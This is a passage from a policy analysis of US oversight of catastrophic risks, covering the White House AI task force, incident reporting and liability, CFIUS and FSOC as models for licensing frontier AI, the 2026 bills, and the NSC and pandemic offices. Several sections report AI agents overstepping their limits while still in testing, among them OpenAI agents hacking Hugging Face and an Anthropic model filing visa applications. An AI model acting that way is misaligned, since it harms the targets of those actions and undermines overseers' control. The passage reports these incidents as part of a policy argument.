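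GovAI, a research organization on AI governance, objects that current regimes do not ensure an independent investigation after an incident is reported. OpenAI let an outside group investigate the Hugging Face attack, but the limited scope of voluntary inquiries into such incidents has left important questions open. OpenAI reported the same attack to the European Union's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The AI Office has statutory power to investigate, although lawyers disagree about whether the statute covers this attack. The Super Intelligence Force could ask OpenAI the same questions but could not require it to answer.

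### A change of approach in November

The task force met again on November 12, according to the Reuters report cited by EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Members discussed standards for AI developers and ways to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI. This extended the reporting effort from the companies that build models to the possible victims of attacks.

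The task force came at a bad time. A 2015 law that underlies much of the cyber threat information sharing between companies and the government was due to expire in December, as Constantin noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026). The law protects companies from some lawsuits over the information they share. The task force can urge a bank to report an attack, but only Congress can renew that protection.

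The members also softened their position on punishment. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the news page of the software company Emergent, describes advice that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that report serious incidents. Officials reportedly feared that existing enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. The article is a weak source for an important claim and gives a different date for the meeting, but a Newsroom America listing supports its main point. The listing mentions a November 23 update from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, on the task force's recommendations about liability for cyberattacks.

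The new advice is in tension with the administration's earlier position. Bessent refused to shield AI companies in September, and in mid-October *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) still described legal liability as the administration's way of enforcing AI safety. The two positions are compatible if agencies are lenient with companies that report while courts continue to hold them responsible for damage. American aviation has taken a similar approach for decades, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator.

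But companies still have much to fear under that arrangement. Even if an agency decides not to bring a case, it cannot stop a victim from suing or a state attorney general from investigating, and both could use a frank report. Hoefer points out that such a report may record what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Fully protecting these reports would require a law, and victims would lose evidence as a result.

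### Objections and advice

The first complaint about the task force was that CISA was missing. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" at the launch. The omission was strange because Trump had told the group to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure operators, and CISA already works with them. The June order had included CISA in several tasks. The agency was not shut out for long, since it helped write the October guidance, but Emergent does not list its director among the officials at the November meeting.

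The leadership is also short of technical knowledge. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, and Kupor came from venture capital. The outside advisers announced at the launch, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, bring experience in diplomacy and business. Senior officials need staff who know how to test a model for biological weapons knowledge, even if they don't need to know themselves, and no technical staff has been visible so far. The PCAST report may fill some of the gap.

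The administration bases its case for a light approach on competition with other countries. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and on CNBC he dismissed the idea of a slowdown. On this view, rules written in haste would burden American companies and leave Chinese ones untouched. There is also a practical argument, since the companies know more about their models than any agency does and can change their own standards faster than an agency can change a regulation. Both arguments support consulting the companies, but neither shows that the companies should make the final decisions on safety.

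Three days after the launch, the Council on Foreign Relations published *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. Nguyen accepts self-regulation but wants outsiders involved. He expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that sets rules for its own members. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises stockbrokers and which Clayton oversaw at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen sees five difficulties: who sets the standards, whether the public and allied countries accept them, how to respond to incidents, how to make openly released models safe, and how to stay ahead of China.

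On standards, he warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves by that definition. He wants a national laboratory or similar research center to represent the concerns of the security agencies, and a technology policy group to represent the public. Banks and hospitals that use AI should also be able to join the organization. If the companies rejected these groups' advice, the groups could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer. The task force and the organization would jointly decide how companies should notify the government of serious incidents.

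FINRA's power over brokers depends on federal law, which makes it a less encouraging precedent for an AI industry body. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. A broker whom FINRA expels loses his business. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked its industry's safety rules could leave and a new developer would never have to join, so the arrangements for membership and appeals would bind only the companies that accepted them. The Council on Foreign Relations advice partly allows for this, since the task force would consider whether the organization needed legal backing.

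### An earlier task force: TRAINS

The Biden administration had already created an interagency group on AI with a much narrower purpose, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Commerce Department's current testing center (CAISSI), chaired the taskforce. Its members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, DHS (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health.

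TRAINS existed to test AI models. A general AI laboratory cannot safely check whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, because the people who could recognize a correct answer work with secret information. The Energy Department has those people, and TRAINS was meant to let them work with the institute's AI specialists, develop shared methods and run joint exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. Its subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and conventional military uses. Little of its work is public, so it is hard to judge how well it succeeded.

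TRAINS had the expertise that the Super Intelligence Force lacks, but nobody in it could settle a dispute between cabinet secretaries or get a quick decision from the President. It also had no power over companies, and the institute depended on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models.

The two designs would work better together, with a technical group doing the tests and a political group acting on the results. The government now has parts of both. At the November meeting, officials discussed testing by the NSA and CAISSI under the June order. The difficulty is connecting the two groups without letting politics influence the findings. CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House has already raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

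### Speed, secrecy and short lives

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter 16 days after the companies signed the accord, whereas the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act took six months to pass and another 22 months to produce its first public assessment. When a new danger appears within a single summer, as rogue AI agents did, only the President can organize the government in time. He can also pick people he listens to. Most departments will answer a request from a group that reports to his chief of staff. S. 4488 tried to secure the same cooperation by giving its committee a presidential co-chair.

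A President can also keep a task force's work out of public view. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many committees that advise the government to hold open meetings and release their papers, but it exempts those made up entirely of federal officials. Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force of 2001 relied on this exemption. Critics argued that industry lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto.

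Whether Sacks is a member or only an adviser could affect how open the task force must be. Riley describes him as an adviser from outside government, while *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) includes him among the members. If he only gives advice, the task force can probably meet in private and withhold its papers. Trump has promised that it will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, but these groups have no known right to see a draft or receive a reply.

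A body like this also depends on the President's continued interest. He can stop calling its meetings without formally abolishing it, and his successor can ignore its recommendations. That makes it poorly suited to work that needs years of steady attention, such as collecting near-misses until patterns appear. This dependence also weakens the promises the task force makes to companies. The November advice on liability does not bind the agencies that received it, and the 12 months will end in late 2027. A company deciding whether to report a dangerous failure has to guess what policy will apply when an investigator reads its report.

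## Power to decide: the foreign-investment committee as a model for AI oversight

Unlike the Super Intelligence Force, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can bind private companies. It reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and some purchases of land, for risks to national security. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. The other regular members are the secretaries of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the U.S. Trade Representative and the OSTP director. The committee can impose conditions on a buyer, and the President can prohibit a deal that no conditions would make safe.

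CFIUS gained its powers gradually, over more than four decades. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975, mainly to monitor foreign investment. Congress gave the President the power to block purchases in 1988, wrote the committee into law in 2007, and extended its reach to some minority investments and real estate in 2018.

### From filing to decision

Nippon Steel's nearly $15 billion purchase of U.S. Steel went through every stage of the process. It started with a notice, a detailed filing about the companies and the deal. Most filings are voluntary, but the law requires them for certain investments in sensitive technology and for some in which a foreign government has a large stake. Companies with simpler deals can submit a declaration of about five pages and get an answer within 30 days.

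Buyers often have good reason to file even when they don't have to. The committee can open a case on its own initiative after a sale has closed, and the President can then order the buyer to give up the business. A deal the committee has cleared receives a "safe harbor", which means the government will not reopen it unless the companies gave false information or seriously broke their agreement.

Once the Treasury accepts a notice, the committee has 45 days to review it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Director of National Intelligence has the first 30 days to analyze the threat from the buyer. The Director has no vote and no part in policy, which helps keep the analysis independent. (By contrast, the Director chairs the Super Intelligence Force.) Members also consider how vulnerable the American business is and how much damage exploiting that weakness would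 cause. Even a buyer from an allied country can therefore pose a risk if it would control something the military needs.

The Treasury Secretary chooses a lead agency to handle each case for the committee. Treasury often shares the job with a department that knows the industry, such as Commerce or Defense for a steelmaker. Under the White House's *Executive Order 11858*, other members can make their own inquiries but can contact the companies only through the lead agency or in its presence. This protects the companies from contradictory demands and makes it harder for them to play one department against another.

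If concerns remain after the review, a 45-day investigation follows. Other grounds for an investigation include foreign-government control of the buyer (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The executive order also lets a single member force an investigation by telling the chair that the deal still threatens national security.

During either stage, the committee can negotiate a mitigation agreement, a contract meant to reduce the risk. A department that wants conditions must first describe the risk in writing and propose measures to address it. If the committee approves them, the lead agency negotiates with the companies. An agreement might limit who can see a technology, keep certain operations in the United States or put a government-approved director on the board. The committee must expect the agreement to work, and officials must be able to check whether the companies comply.

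When members cannot agree, those who favor a different recommendation must explain it in writing, and the President decides. On December 23, 2024, the committee referred the proposed purchase of U.S. Steel to President Biden after failing to agree on its security risks (Khalil 2024). Biden had 15 days to announce a decision. To block a deal, a President must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and conclude that other laws do not give him adequate means to address the threat. Biden prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025.

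That would normally have ended the matter, but in April President Trump gave the committee 45 days to examine the deal again. On June 13 he allowed it on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and they completed the merger five days later. The terms that the companies made public include a "golden share", which gives the government special rights in U.S. Steel (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). U.S. Steel now needs federal consent to close certain plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel’s Acquisition of U.S. Steel*.

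### How the committee gets agreement

In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counted 140 declarations and 207 notices. It cleared 67 percent of these cases within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days lost to government shutdowns. It investigated 114 of the notices and cleared 15 after reaching mitigation agreements. Only two of the notices ended with a presidential order against the deal. Over ten years, companies filed 2,263 notices and presidents decided nine cases.

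The committee stops more deals than those nine decisions suggest. In seven other cases from 2025, companies abandoned their deals because the committee could find no adequate conditions or because they would not accept the ones it proposed. The prospect of a presidential order is usually enough to stop a deal. It also gives departments a reason not to insist on extreme conditions, which they would have to defend in writing to a President who may overrule them.

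S. 4488 gave its catastrophic risk committee no way to settle a disagreement. For CFIUS, the law defines which deals it can examine and sets a deadline for each case, and the President must decide if the members cannot. CFIUS also benefits from having the Treasury as its chair, because the Treasury's interest in attracting foreign money balances the security departments' caution. The Treasury Secretary can act for the whole committee after consulting the members.

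### Delays, politics and the Ralls case

The deadlines are looser in practice than in law. When time runs short, companies can ask to withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the review period. They did this with 51 of the notices from 2025, mostly to gain time to consider the committee's conditions. Companies may have little choice but to ask if the alternative is a referral to the President. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel refiled in September 2024, which moved the decision past the presidential election.

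The clock also stops when Congress fails to fund the government. Three funding lapses in late 2025 and early 2026 suspended the committee's deadlines for more than 120 days in total. During the longest, from February 14 to April 30, 2026, only parts of DHS, one of the committee's nine member agencies, lacked money, but the law stopped the clock for the whole committee.

Leaving the final decision to the President invites political influence. According to TribLive, the committee was divided in both its first and second reviews of U.S. Steel, so both presidents could point to officials who agreed with them. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Timeline of Nippon Steel Acquiring U.S. Steel* lists a June 5 deadline for the second process, which ran past it. The law firm Freshfields criticized a growing willingness to "subordinate the process to politics". There is a case for letting an elected President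 settle a close question about the national interest, since voters know whom to blame. But a company cannot be sure that satisfying most of the committee will count for much.

Companies also have limited recourse in court, because the law bars judges from reviewing a President's decision to block a deal. The Ralls Corporation, an American company with Chinese owners, found a partial way around this. In March 2012 it bought four companies that were planning wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training area. The committee ordered Ralls to stop construction and restricted its access to the sites. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

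Ralls sued, and in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in its favor. The ban on judicial review did not prevent the court from considering whether the procedure was fair, as Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains. The court held that the government had taken the company's property without due process. The government had to notify Ralls of the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, according to *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014). It could still withhold classified evidence, so a company may lose a business without learning the main reason.

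Enforcement takes a lot of work. In 2025 the committee identified thousands of deals that companies might have needed to report. It investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. By the end of the year it was also monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its members had made 40 site visits.

### A council that votes

The Financial Stability Oversight Council settles disagreements by voting. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to look for dangers to the whole financial system. It has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary as chair, the heads of eight financial regulators and an independent insurance expert.

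The council can decide that the failure of a financial company, such as a large insurer, would threaten the financial system. The Federal Reserve then supervises that company. Each member has one vote, but a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes the chair, who is the Treasury Secretary. The President has no formal part in the decision, which suits a council whose members mostly lead agencies that Congress meant to keep at a distance from the White House.

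The council also has its own researchers in the Office of Financial Research, a part of the Treasury that can demand data from financial companies and gets its money from fees on the largest ones. CFIUS relied more on its members' experts until 2025, when the Treasury set up an in-house branch of scientists, engineers and data specialists.

In 2013 and 2014 the council placed four companies under Federal Reserve supervision, but none of those decisions lasted. The insurer MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge threw out the decision against it, partly because the council had not weighed the costs to the company. The council had released the other three by late 2018. An AI oversight body modeled on the council would have to defend its reasoning in court much more fully than a President does when he blocks a purchase. Developers would have better protection against arbitrary decisions, but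 officials might struggle to defend a ban that depended on new and disputed tests.

### Four homes for AI oversight

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal licenses for the most advanced AI models. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an archived copy of their text, covers models that use more than 10^26 computing operations in training and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Developers would notify the government before training and obtain a license before release. A low-risk model might get a license for open release, while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers.

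The license would depend only on whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators offered four options for who would make that judgment: a new interagency body (possibly modeled on CFIUS), the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

An interagency body would suit AI risks involving nuclear weapons, disease and cyberattacks, because the experts on these subjects work in different departments. It could combine their findings into one decision without letting any one department control the process. But committee members have other jobs, so someone else would have to test the AI models, and the committee might simply approve the testers' conclusions.

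The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had already examined similar choices in its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023). The memo warns repeatedly about such "rubber-stamping" when one office reviews an AI system and then passes it to another. It also considers a White House office, an option the senators did not include. Such an office would be neutral among the departments but could not itself regulate companies or force independent agencies to follow its guidance.

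Housing the office in an existing department would be faster and cheaper than building a new agency, and the office could draw on its host's legal powers. Commerce has NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls sensitive exports. Energy has supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets. But the host might shape the office to suit the department's older duties. Commerce also exists to promote American business, so other departments might doubt its neutrality when licensing would delay a profitable product.

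A new agency would have no older mission to distract it and could build expertise over many years. It would also cost the most and take the longest to set up. The Special Competitive Studies Project worried that a new agency would duplicate the work of regulators who understand particular industries, or draw that work away from them. A new agency for medical AI, for example, would know less about medicine than the Food and Drug Administration. That objection is weaker for an AI model that can help with many kinds of weapons, since no industry regulator is responsible for all of them.

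By December 2024 the senators, now joined by Maggie Hassan, had chosen Commerce. Their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created an AI Safety Review Office under a new under secretary nominated by the President. According to Burgan, a reporter for the technology news site MeriTalk, the office would ensure that the most advanced models were evaluated before release, in a process similar to CFIUS reviews. The bill therefore borrowed the committee's procedure but put one department in charge. It expired two weeks later when that Congress ended.

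A low-ranking office in Commerce could still struggle to get senior officials' attention in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging the department's existing testing center and giving its director a direct line to the President and the NSC. This would keep the testers together while giving them some of an interagency body's access.

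The choice depends heavily on which risks the body must judge. Departments already have most of the knowledge needed to judge nuclear and biological weapons risks, so a committee could assemble it. No department has comparable experience with loss of control, which the senators' framework did not cover. A committee judging that risk would have little expertise to pool until somebody built up a technical staff.

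### Would the method suit AI models?

A CFIUS for AI would need a trigger as clear as the sale of a company. A model's release seems similar, since it has a date and a responsible company, but some of the danger comes before release. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face and the Anthropic model that filed visa applications were both still being tested. The senators' framework partly addressed this by requiring notice before training. The framework's computing threshold would need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

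Approval of an AI model would also have to give less lasting protection than approval of a purchase does. Users find new ways to apply a model after release, and developers keep updating it or connecting it to new tools, so a permanent safe harbor would be reckless. But without one, developers would have much less reason to file voluntarily, so Congress would have to make filing mandatory from the start.

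The full CFIUS process can take 105 days, even without extensions, and a developer might have a newer model ready by then. An AI body could probably work faster because it would deal with few companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five leading developers in the United States. Evaluators could get to know each of them and begin testing before a model was finished.

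The small number of AI companies has a drawback, though. CFIUS handles hundreds of cases a year, and because most are routine, it can concentrate on the difficult ones. Nearly every AI case might resemble the U.S. Steel case, with a famous company, a lot of money and a President under pressure to take a side.

The committee's risk analysis would be the hardest part to copy. Intelligence agencies have long experience of studying foreign governments and the companies close to them. But Khan notes that AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control, and that even tests of whether a model can help with weapons lack common methods. A model may also fail to show a dangerous ability because the testers asked the wrong questions. If experts from different departments disagree about what a test result means, sending the dispute to the President will get a decision within 15 days, but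 it won't improve the evidence.

Mitigation agreements would transfer more easily to AI. An agreement could restrict a model to vetted customers, require stronger protection against theft or place an independent monitor in the company. Developers want to release their products as much as buyers want to close deals, so officials would have similar bargaining power if the law forbade release without approval. They would have to use it before release, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whereas a President can make a foreign buyer sell a company years after the purchase.

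Developers would probably cite the Ralls ruling if the government blocked a finished model. Congress would do better to decide in advance what evidence developers could see and how they could respond to it. Some test results would have to stay secret, since a precise account of how a model helped design a weapon could be dangerous.

### Proposals and bills in 2026

In June 2026, federal officials showed that they could restrain AI companies without a licensing law. They used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, which led the company to disable two of them temporarily. OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these actions excessive, and industry leaders complained that the government was improvising, as Claims Journal reported in July.

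OpenAI proposed its own system on June 2 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal would give the Commerce testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a permanent legal basis and more money, and the center's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. Other agencies would supply experts and data. Once the center had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo evaluation before public release. The center could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings along with its response.

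The center would also have a deadline, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the evaluation was late. Khan observes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as the center had the staff and equipment to keep up. CFIUS has nearly the opposite rule, since its deadlines stop during a funding lapse and a deal under review usually has to wait. Under OpenAI's plan, a long shutdown could let an untested model reach the public. OpenAI is reasonably concerned that an understaffed office could hold up a safe model for months, but its plan puts the risk of delay on the public. The plan also gives Congress a reason to fund the center properly.

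Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Khan reports that under this proposal the government could block or reverse deployment of models that failed. The proposal is closer to the senators' licensing plan than to OpenAI's. An aviation regulator, however, can rely on decades of accident investigations and settled engineering tests. If the tests were expensive, both companies would have an advantage over smaller rivals, and Khan warns that OpenAI's requirements could act as a "tollbooth" for startups.

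The administration considered a third approach in July. Treasury Secretary Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission, similar to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a comparable plan that week. Technical experts would review models, government laboratories would help design the tests, and the industry would pay. Industry money could attract skilled staff faster than a congressional appropriation, but it would make the regulator dependent on the companies it judged. It was also unclear how the commission, whose expertise is in financial markets, would supervise tests for biological weapons.

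Members of Congress have been working on their own versions. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. The Senate negotiations and Senator Cantwell's principles followed in September and October, but no law had yet settled who would oversee the models.

The main disagreement is now about whether officials should have the power to stop a release, more than about which department should have it. Supporters can point to CFIUS, where presidents rarely block a deal but companies accept conditions because they know a deal could be blocked. If officials can only recommend changes, the company that profits from the release decides whether to make them. The argument against a veto is that the tests are immature and that officials get more blame for a disaster than for delaying a useful product. They might therefore block too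 many releases, which would put American developers at some disadvantage in competing with China. A narrow veto, such as one that applied only after a model failed a specified test for weapons capability, would limit that disadvantage.

Congress also has to decide when the new system would replace state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before federal evaluators had working tests, the state rules would be gone before the federal system could function.

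## Working with the National Security Council: the White House pandemic offices

Most catastrophic risks, unlike the sale of a company, come with neither a filed notice nor a legal deadline for a decision. If a new virus starts spreading abroad and the President has to decide something, such as whether to stop flights, the question normally reaches him through the committees of the NSC.

### From the working level to the President

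President Trump set the current rules on his first day back in office, in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). They keep the four levels that Presidents have used since 1989:

| Level | Who attends | Who chairs | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy coordination committees | Officials at about assistant secretary rank | NSC staff | Work out options and follow up decisions |
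| Deputies Committee | Deputy secretaries | Principal deputy national security adviser | Check that options are ready for a decision |
| Principals Committee | Cabinet secretaries | National security adviser | Agree on advice to the President, or settle smaller matters |
| National Security Council | The President, Vice President and cabinet members | The President | Advise the President, who decides |

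If a dangerous strain of flu were spreading in another country and HHS wanted to stop flights from there, a policy coordination committee would meet first, with officials from HHS, the State Department, the Transportation Department and the intelligence agencies. They would compare a full ban, airport screening and leaving the flights alone. The deputies might send the plan back if nobody had worked out how to bring Americans home. Then the principals would vote.

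The principals reach consensus only if every voting official present supports the same option or formally abstains. If anyone objects, the question goes up to the NSC. The principals also vote on whether the matter needs the President's attention, and a single member who thinks it does can send it to the NSC, so a department that loses the argument has a way to appeal.

In *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process*, a critique addressed to Mike Waltz as Trump's incoming national security adviser, the Federation of American Scientists argues that the search for consensus does harm because agencies can in effect veto options that threaten their interests. As a result, the President often sees only a recommendation that every department can accept. Trump's memorandum partly addresses this by directing the NSC staff to develop their own options and report disagreements accurately.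 But officials can still quietly settle on a weak compromise at a lower level, leaving the staff with no disagreement to report.

The National Security Council's membership is odd for handling a pandemic. The director of the White House pandemic office has a seat by law, alongside the secretaries of State, Defense, Treasury and Energy. The HHS Secretary, who runs most of the federal health agencies, has no seat and attends only by invitation. The Deputies Committee's regular members include nobody from HHS or the pandemic office.

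The Homeland Security Council complicates matters further. President George W. Bush created it after the September 11 attacks to advise him on dangers inside the country, and Congress put it into law in 2002. It now shares the NSC's staff and most of its members. The NSC meets as the Homeland Security Council on topics that the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser have agreed on in advance, and the homeland security adviser sets the agenda for those meetings. A pandemic that started abroad would become a domestic problem within weeks, so the two advisers would need to settle early which of them was in charge.

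### A new memorandum for each President

Presidents usually issue a memorandum organizing the National Security Council early in their terms (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Trump signed his first in January 2017 and, according to a list of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists, replaced it less than ten weeks later. The new version removed his chief strategist, Steve Bannon, from the Principals Committee. President Biden issued his own memorandum in February 2021, which Trump revoked in 2025. *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, compares Biden's memorandum with Trump's 2025 replacement and finds that Trump's gives officials more discretion over who takes part.

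The number of staff also changes. In *The Purge*, Curlee (2026) counts roughly 100 policy staff under President Clinton, 222 at the peak under President Obama, 119 late in Trump's first term and 186 at the end of Biden's. Most are detailees, career officials on loan from departments such as State and Defense for a year or two. Congress responded to the growth under Obama by capping the professional staff at 200, but it never set a minimum.

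### The staff cuts of 2025

On January 22, 2025, the White House dismissed 160 National Security Council detailees. More dismissals followed in April, and on May 1 Trump removed Waltz and dozens of others. Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting national security adviser while continuing to run the State Department. Defense One (2026) puts the staff after the May cuts at around 150, while Curlee counts fewer than 50 policy experts by June. The figures probably measure different things. Bolton, a former Trump national security adviser, notes in Bolton PAC's *Will Trump Blow Up the National Security Council?* that some counts include administrative and Situation Room staff and others do not.

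The working level was disrupted most. According to Curlee, the White House chief of staff suspended the assistant secretaries' meetings early in the term, and they could restart only with the personal approval of Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. She wrote in July 2026 that the meetings had never returned to their normal pace. Miller's Homeland Security Council ran smoothly and took on counterterrorism and cybersecurity as well as immigration.

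Curlee was the NSC's acting senior director for intelligence programs until the White House dismissed her in the April purge, so she is not a neutral source. Her best evidence comes from the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The State Department did not urge Americans in the region to leave until two days after the first strikes, when airlines could no longer fly out of much of it. Working-level committees are meant to prevent that kind of failure, and one would have brought together the officials planning the strikes and those responsible for citizens abroad. Her other main example is weaker. The White House underestimated the risk that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned Trump about it, so the information reached him anyway.

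There is a serious case for a small NSC. *Revisiting NSC Reform* (Golub, 2021) argues that the council had displaced the departments that are supposed to conduct foreign policy, with little accountability to the public. *Now is the time to get the National Security Council right*, by American Global Strategies, a consulting firm co-founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, also accuses NSC staff in Democratic administrations of dictating to cabinet departments. *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (Slattery, Pamuk and Landay, 2026) reports that even under Biden, some State and Pentagon officials privately resented the NSC's dominance. But a smaller staff that still brought the departments together would meet most of these complaints, and stopping the meetings goes much further than that.

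Rubio began to rebuild his control in 2026. In late May he brought in Mike Needham, a trusted aide from the State Department, as a deputy national security adviser, and Slattery and colleagues wrote that the NSC might regain some influence. By August another deputy, Andy Baker, was leaving, according to Slattery's *White House national security official to depart administration* (2026). In September Trump dropped the word "acting" from Rubio's title. KFBK News Radio's *President Trump Appoints Marco Rubio As National Security Adviser* (2026) notes that Rubio is the first person since Henry Kissinger in the 1970s to be both secretary of state and national security adviser.

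Holding both posts makes it harder for the national security adviser to present every department's view fairly, as the job requires, because he now runs one of those departments. For catastrophic risks, though, the missing working-level meetings probably matter more. Cabinet secretaries can deal with a war that is already in the news, but they seldom have time for a disease that has infected forty people, and without a committee below them nobody is obliged to bring it to their attention.

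### A pandemic directorate, merged and restored

When the Ebola epidemic began in West Africa in 2014, the White House had no permanent team for outbreaks, and President Obama had to appoint a temporary coordinator. His National Security Council later set up a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense, led by a senior director whose only job was to prepare for the next epidemic.

In May 2018 John Bolton, then the national security adviser, merged the National Security Council's pandemic directorate with two others, which dealt with arms control and with terrorism using weapons of mass destruction. The head of the pandemic team, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the White House. Some of the biodefense staff stayed, but their new senior director was also responsible for nuclear and chemical weapons.

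When COVID-19 reached the United States less than two years later, former officials disagreed about the effects of the merger. Beth Cameron, who had run the original directorate, argued in the Washington Post in March 2020 that closing it had contributed to a slow response. She wrote that her office would have given early warning and that its absence left the White House without a clear structure for handling the outbreak. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that the subjects they covered overlapped and that combining the experts had made them stronger. Bolton also denied that the merger had weakened the country's defenses.

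Events in early 2020 support Cameron's argument about leadership. HHS Secretary Alex Azar ran the White House task force from late January, Vice President Mike Pence replaced him a month later, and in March FEMA took over much of the coordination. Changing leaders twice in two months slows a response, and a senior official with a prepared plan and the President's confidence might have prevented the changes. Testing was also delayed, because the first CDC test kits were faulty and the Food and Drug Administration did not let other laboratories use their own tests widely until the end of February. Part of a White House pandemic office's job is to notice and break such deadlocks between agencies.

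Morrison's argument about warnings is the stronger one. The New York Times reported in April 2020 that the NSC's pandemic staff had received intelligence in early January predicting that the virus would spread to the United States. Within weeks they were raising options such as keeping people home from work, but Trump waited until March to recommend such steps. A larger directorate could not have made him act on the warnings.

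Obama's staff left a pandemic playbook, a guide to the first decisions in an outbreak, and Trump's team was briefed on it in 2017, when the directorate still existed. The playbook was shelved, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*, which draws on reporting by Politico. So the directorate had trouble getting its superiors' attention even before Bolton merged it. The merger probably slowed the response somewhat, but it was a smaller problem than the President's reluctance to act and the testing failures.

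Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 and brought Cameron back to lead it. More Americans died of COVID-19 that year than in 2020, which is a reason not to expect too much from restoring an office. But it is weak evidence about the directorate, because the virus had become more contagious and circulated for the whole year, and many people declined the new vaccines.

### The office that Congress created

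In December 2022, Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemics, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, through the PREVENT Pandemics Act. The office's director advises the President and coordinates the agencies, and the President can appoint the director without Senate confirmation. Congress also passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act that month, but that act did not create an interagency committee.

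Biden took until July 2023 to name a director, Paul Friedrichs, a military surgeon and retired Air Force general. Friedrichs had recently joined the NSC as senior director for global health security and biodefense, according to *White House launches Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, so the new office had close ties to the old directorate from the start. At its peak in 2024 the office had 15 employees. They spent much of their time on a new playbook for outbreaks, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, and helped finish other policies on biological threats.

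The Biden staff left when the administration changed. Infectious disease experts were relieved by reports in February 2025 that the White House had chosen Gerald Parker, a biosecurity specialist, to run the office, according to STAT (2025). He resigned that summer. Accounts differ on whether he ever held the title. NOTUS reports that the administration appointed him to lead the office, while Think Global Health wrote that the office had been without a director since the inauguration. He may have done the job from a position at the NSC. After he left, the office was empty for about a year.

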